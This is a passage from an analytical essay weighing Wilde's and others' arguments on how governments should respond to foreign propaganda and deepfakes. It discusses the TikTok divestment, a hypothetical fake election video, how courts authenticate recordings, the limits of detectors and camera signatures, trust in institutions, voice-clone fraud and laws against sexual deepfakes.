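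Congress passed the law in April 2024, requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. The justices relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data and did not decide whether fear of propaganda would have been enough. TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day, and Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%.

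The outcome leaves Wilde's objection to the propaganda argument largely untested. A forced sale differs from ordinary censorship because it changes who controls the platform without requiring officials to judge any post. The threatened ban was much closer to what he feared, because it would have shut out millions of American users as well as ByteDance.

### Blaming foreigners for domestic problems

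Wilde's remaining argument is that foreign propaganda gives politicians an excuse. A president who can blame Moscow for opposition to Ukraine aid has less need to explain why the aid serves American interests. Confidence in elections can fall without any foreign government's involvement. *Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* describes an experiment after the 2018 midterms in which fraud claims lowered that confidence, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump.

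The *Foreign Affairs* essay gives the example of a false story that President Zelenskyy's advisers had bought two yachts for $75 million. Journalists accused Republicans of parroting Russian propaganda. But J. D. Vance, then a senator, had joked about buying Zelenskyy a yacht in July 2023, months before the Russians presented the rumour as news.

The Clemson study of Storm-1516 that Jackson and Hendrix covered complicates this account, since posts about Zelenskyy almost never mentioned a yacht until the Russian story came out. Americans may well have started the rumour, but Russia may still have made it much more prominent. Wilde is right that officials shouldn't blame Moscow for a domestic grievance, but they can say who amplified the rumour without excusing the politicians who repeated it.

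### The case for speaking up

Officials can often expose covert foreign activity without deciding whether the message is true. Rid told Hendrix about West German journalists who obtained American nuclear targeting plans. They were nearly certain that the KGB had leaked the plans and that the plans were accurate. Rid thinks journalists should publish such material and make its source clear. An agency could likewise report that a foreign intelligence service runs an account and let readers judge its posts. This avoids much of the referee problem, though officials still choose which accounts to expose and when.

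An agency can also look partisan by staying silent. Doughty faulted the FBI, which had held Hunter Biden's laptop since December 2019, for declining to tell Facebook whether the laptop was real when the company asked in October 2020. Voters who learn after an election that an agency kept quiet about a foreign operation may reasonably feel that it withheld information they were owed. Wilde and his co-authors themselves warn that playing down foreign campaigns leaves the public unprepared.

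Some official information also seems to help. Scientific American reported an experiment in which plain explanations of election security reduced belief in false statements from 19.5% to 10.6%. When the explanations included a warning about conspiracy theories, belief fell slightly less, to 12.3%. The American material came from CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" web page, which the agency has since deleted.

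That deletion was part of a wider government retreat from countering foreign influence operations. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in a memo that cited other priorities and the risk of prosecutorial abuse. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed his department's office for countering foreign information manipulation, which he accused of censoring Americans. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reported that by August CISA, the FBI and the State Department had all cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign operations with private companies.

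Wilde doesn't appear to have taken a public position on these closures, and his arguments don't imply support for them. The *Foreign Affairs* essay calls disrupting foreign propaganda important work if investigators do it thoroughly, accurately and proportionately. Belogolova told Hendrix that government intelligence had helped companies find things they couldn't find alone. A government can stop asking companies to remove content and still keep the analysts who know which accounts are foreign. Without those analysts, it has less basis for deciding that an operation is safe to ignore.

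### An illustration: a fake video before an election

The following example is hypothetical and does not come from Wilde. A week before an election, an agency finds an AI-generated video of a Senate candidate promising a donor that she will cut pensions. The agency has good evidence that a foreign contractor made the video, which has 900 views.

Wilde's arguments favour saying nothing publicly about the video. An announcement would probably reach far more people than the video has, and would give the contractor a success to report to its client. But the agency should keep checking the view count, in case paid influencers pick the video up as they did Storm-1516's stories. Such monitoring is practical for one video but would be much harder for 5,000, which is where Wilde's warning about hypervigilance applies.

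Telling the candidate privately fits Wilde's arguments well. She knows whether she said the words, and can prepare a reply or ignore the video. The main danger is favouritism, so the agency should offer the same notice to every candidate under a rule published before the campaign. She might still publicise the video to win sympathy, but then a politician, rather than the agency, would be making the political choice.

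A public warning is much harder to justify when the video has only 900 views. It would give the story new life, and half the electorate may suspect an agency that answers to the president of protecting his ally. If a television network picks up the video, the first problem mostly disappears because voters have already heard the story. The agency could then release its evidence about the contractor without commenting on the candidate's pension policy. A video giving the wrong election date would deserve a faster response, since officials can repeat the correct date without mentioning the video.

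Wilde's arguments are strongest against asking platforms to remove the video. Even a polite request from a government can feel like pressure, and if it became public, the contractor could claim that Washington was hiding something. The agency could instead send the companies its evidence that the account is foreign and covert, and let them apply their own rules. The Missouri settlement allows CISA to do this as long as it makes no threat.

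When the video has 900 views, the agency should probably tell the candidate, share the account evidence with the platform, and prepare a public statement in case it is needed. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes a strand of research predicting that particular falsehoods will do harm in particular circumstances. A rule specifying in advance which circumstances trigger a warning would also make it harder for the agency to base its decision on which candidate the video hurts.

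## What to strengthen besides detection technology

Even an agency that mostly leaves online content alone has to deal with recordings that may be fake. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde accepts that a decade of progress in machine learning has made deepfakes easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings. But he argues that better safeguards are available, and that they are institutional rather than digital.

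Carnegie's summary of the paper doesn't name a particular institution. Legal scholars, not Wilde, have worked out a detailed example, the courtroom. The phrase "institutional backstop" in the paper's subtitle seems to be a response to Rini, who called recordings an "epistemic backstop" in 2020.

### The dispute over what recordings do

Rini starts with testimony, which is how people learn most of what they know about public events. They can usually rely on what others tell them because a speaker caught lying, or talking out of ignorance, loses their reputation. Recordings make testimony more reliable, partly by correcting false accounts afterwards. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, but he resigned within weeks of having to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry.

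Rini thinks the more important effect is that people take more care with the truth when someone may have recorded them. In 2017 Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, and later admitted that he had none. Many observers then found Comey more credible, because he had spoken knowing that a tape might exist.

Deepfakes threaten both effects. Rini worries less that people will believe fakes than that they will stop believing genuine recordings. A politician caught on tape can blame a deepfake, and might be right. After a few public disputes of this kind, which she calls "backstop crises", people would trust a recording as they do a painting, only as far as they trusted its maker. Something similar has already happened in Gabon, where President Ali Bongo appeared in a video in late 2018 after a stroke and some opponents claimed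 that a machine had generated it. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that recordings never had the independence Rini attributes to them. He compares them to instruments such as thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. Someone who watches a news video likewise relies on camera operators, editors and broadcasters to follow professional norms. Deceptive deepfakes break those norms, as misleading edits and false captions already did. On this view, deepfakes make video less reliable but don't turn it into a different kind of evidence.

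Wilde's history of photography supports his argument. In 1871 Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, which he made by posing actors and pasting on the heads of real Communards. Film-makers used toy boats to represent naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898, and that year the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes". Newspapers eventually got rid of much of this fakery without a technical fix. Press photographers built a professional identity around a commitment to facts, and "faker" became an insult.

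Rini anticipates the comparison with older fakes and replies that people could tolerate doubtful photographs partly because they could ask for video. In 2016 a reporter said that Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm. The campaign said no camera had captured it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. The videos were convincing because hardly anyone could have faked both overnight, but it is no longer safe to assume that so few people could.

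Habgood-Coote seems right about where trust in recordings comes from, and his newspaper example supports an institutional remedy well. But newspapers took decades to change, and they were a fairly small number of organisations that could discipline their staff, whereas anyone can now publish a video. He also relied on how crude the deepfakes of 2022 looked, including one in which Volodymyr Zelenskyy's head sat off-centre on his neck, and this part of his argument is no longer convincing. Rini's worry about the transition holds up better, because although people managed before recordings existed, nobody alive has practice at doing without them.

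### How a court tests a recording

In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) consider the worst case, in which fakes cost nothing to make and no examination of the file can distinguish them from genuine media. They argue that courts could cope by treating a recording as they treat a witness, a painting or anything else that might be false, and letting the two sides argue over it.

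Courts took a long time to accept that ordinary people could judge who was lying. In the eleventh century, an accused person might have to carry a hot iron for nine paces, and three days later the court inspected the burns for God's verdict. The Church withdrew its support for these ordeals in 1215. Later rules barred many people considered likely to lie from testifying, including the parties to a case, their spouses and atheists. Legislatures began dropping these rules in the 1840s, and almost anyone can now testify before a jury.

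Jurors aren't good at detecting lies. In experiments, people correctly tell truths from lies about 54% of the time, and watching a speaker's demeanour helps little. According to Diamantis and colleagues, testimony is still usable because jurors also get context, such as whether a story is consistent with itself and with the other evidence.

A video can go through the same process. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the video must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what that side claims. If the video shows a robbery, the prosecutor might have the shopkeeper who ran the camera testify. The defence can ask who had access to the file and whether phone records put the defendant somewhere else.

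The philosopher Don Fallis's account of video evidence, which Diamantis and colleagues discuss, helps explain why context can make up for a weaker recording. On this account, a video is evidence of an event if it is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a juror thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then sees a video that is 50 times more likely to exist if the claim is true. The juror should now be about 98% confident. If fakes become so common that the video is only twice as likely to exist if the claim is true, that confidence should drop to about 67%. Two more pieces of independent evidence, each five times more likely if the claim is true, would bring it back to about 98%, because 2 × 5 × 5 = 50.

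Checking a video against other evidence works only if that evidence is independent. According to an argument from January 2026, generative AI creates whole synthetic environments, not just isolated fakes. A forger who makes a video can also make a second camera angle, messages that mention it and online profiles of people who say they were there. Because all of this comes from one source, it adds almost no evidence that the video is real.

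Fraudsters have already done this on a small scale. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the original message, but seeing familiar faces on the call removed the doubt. A court is better protected because it can order the real people to appear.

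Courts have so far noticed few problems with deepfakes. Diamantis and colleagues searched American case law in September 2024 and got only twenty results for deepfakes. No court in a reported case had found that evidence in the record was a deepfake, though they warn that judges may be missing them. Calling genuine evidence fake has had little success in court either. In one New York case, a party argued that videos deserved little weight because they could be deepfakes, but the court gave them great weight because other evidence showed they were reliable. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* describes such attempts in court as unsuccessful. The tactic is less risky outside court. When Trump falsely claimed in 2024 that photos of Kamala Harris's rally crowds were fake, he didn't have to defend the claim under questioning.

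Diamantis and colleagues expect that whatever solves the problem in court could also solve it elsewhere, which is doubtful because courts have powers and time that most viewers lack. A court can compel witnesses, punish perjury and spend weeks on one recording, while someone who sees a clip on a phone can do none of these things and will probably give it a few seconds. Courts have also dealt with lying witnesses for centuries, which shows that they can keep working with unreliable evidence but not how often they reach the right verdict. The more practical lesson for officials may be to send important disputed recordings to a body that can question people, such as a court or an independent inquiry, and to publish the evidence it relied on.

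Rini notes that phone videos have helped people whom the public tends to disbelieve, such as Black Americans who film police brutality. These people would lose the most if the public trusted a recording only as much as it trusted the person presenting it. An institutional backstop would have to assess unknown witnesses' videos fairly, or it would mainly protect people whom institutions already trust.

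### What detectors and provenance records can establish

A detector looks for traces that software leaves in a file, such as unnatural blinking or a pulse that doesn't match across the body. At best it gives a probability that someone generated or altered the file. It can't show who did it or why, and it won't flag a genuine clip with a false caption.

Detectors also go out of date. Soon after researchers found the blinking test, deepfake makers learned to beat it. Diamantis and colleagues explain this through generative adversarial networks, in which one model generates fakes, a second tries to detect them, and the results are used to improve the first. Many newer generators work differently, but their developers can still use any detector they obtain to refine their fakes. Rini adds that even a reliable detector wouldn't settle the matter for the public, since corrections rarely reach as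 many people as the original fake.

Even an excellent detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 genuine videos and 10 fakes with a tool that is right 99% of the time. The tool will flag about 100 genuine videos along with the 10 fakes, and someone will have to review all of them before the agency says anything.

Provenance records mark genuine files rather than detecting fake ones. A camera can attach a cryptographic signature to a file, and anyone with the right software can later check that the file came from that device and hasn't been changed since. This is more promising than detection, as Diamantis and colleagues acknowledge, but it can be defeated. People can fake a device's location. In 2018 researchers showed how to alter police body-camera footage on the camera itself. The simplest method is to point a signing camera at a screen playing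 a deepfake, which produces a valid signature on a recording of something that never happened. A missing signature is also weak evidence that a recording is fake, because many genuine recordings don't have one.

A detector's users have to trust whoever measured its error rate, and a signature is only as reliable as the organisation that issues the keys and cancels stolen ones. Wihbey (2025), in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, argues that a certificate of authenticity is meaningless to citizens who distrust the certifier. This supports Wilde, but it also weakens his contrast between institutional and digital backstops, because a good provenance scheme is both. If a defence ministry signed its official videos, newsrooms that trusted its key could quickly reject a forged one, but they would still have to decide whether to trust the ministry itself.

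According to *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance* (2025), businesses, financial institutions and public agencies now invest heavily in verification just to keep basic confidence in their operations, and the checks slow digital dealings.

Verification also does nothing for people who don't care whether something is real. Wihbey thinks this describes large parts of the online audience. Rini quotes a Reddit user who asked in 2018 for a fake sexual video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya. Correctly labeling the video as fake would not have spoiled the plan, since the user wrote, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done."

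### Making government easier to trust

Wilde's *From Panic to Policy*, published in 2024 before his paper on deepfakes, proposes a remedy for propaganda in general. If foreign propaganda works mainly on people who already distrust their institutions, governments should give them fewer reasons for distrust. Wilde takes three drivers of trust from a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies: people's access to policymaking, the government's responsiveness to them, and low perceived corruption.

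Much remains to be done to build trust in government. In an OECD survey of 30 countries in late 2023, 44% of people had little or no trust in their national government, while 39% had high or moderately high trust. Among those who felt they had a say in what the government does, 69% trusted it, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none.

That gap probably overstates what reform would achieve. Someone whose party has just won an election may trust the government and feel heard by it without any change in how policy is made. The survey also doesn't test whether people who trust their government are harder for a foreign propagandist to fool. One attraction of Wilde's list is that two of its three items are government actions rather than publicity. A government that won trust through good publicity alone would make its citizens easier to deceive.

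The remedy is also slow, and national-security agencies control very little of it. An intelligence officer can't make a housing office answer its letters, and an election in six weeks won't wait for an anti-corruption drive. What an agency can change is its own conduct. It could keep the originals of recordings it releases, explain how it authenticated them and correct its mistakes quickly. (These steps are an inference from Wilde's argument, and he doesn't list them.)

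Wihbey writes that universities, libraries, journalism and science are under financial and political strain, and that social-media companies have dismantled their safety and election teams. He wants sustained pressure on these companies to pay for journalism at arm's length and to support local news. Pressure from government could raise the same suspicions as official requests to remove posts.

Habgood-Coote worries instead that defending established newspapers and broadcasters will leave their faults in place. He points out that people can also enforce norms without an institution. In 2014, for example, Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose fake Twitter accounts whose owners pretended to be Black. Volunteers have no subpoena power, but the example is a useful corrective to Wilde's emphasis on institutions.

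### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Deepfakes did little visible damage in the 2024 elections, but they hurt people in ways unrelated to political belief. A father can be fooled by a clone of his daughter's voice begging for money whether or not he trusts parliament. Access to policymaking won't help him, but hanging up and calling her usual number might. Firms can do much the same by requiring a second person to approve large payments through a separate channel. Such rules fit the claim of *Pyrite or Panic?* rather well because they work even when the fake is perfect, but they have almost no connection with Wilde's 2024 remedy.

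Wilde's advice is harder to apply to sexual deepfakes. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted about 15,000 deepfakes online, and 96% were pornographic. Habgood-Coote argues that these videos degrade women whether or not any viewer thinks they are real, so neither detectors nor cross-examination address the main harm. He suggests removing the financial incentives for making them, banning the forums on mainstream sites where people share them, and taking down open-source tools.

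Wilde generally distrusts measures against content, mainly because he thinks officials are poor judges of political debate. That objection hardly applies to laws against fake intimate images, where the question is whether a woman consented to the use of her face. Virginia amended its law on non-consensual pornography in 2019 to cover these images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim starts the removal process, so no agency has to search for videos.

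Such laws pose some risk to lawful speech. At least one legal scholar has argued that bans on pornographic deepfakes probably violate the First Amendment, and a short deadline may lead platforms to delete content before checking it. Still, applying Wilde's caution about propaganda to these videos would leave their victims with very little help.
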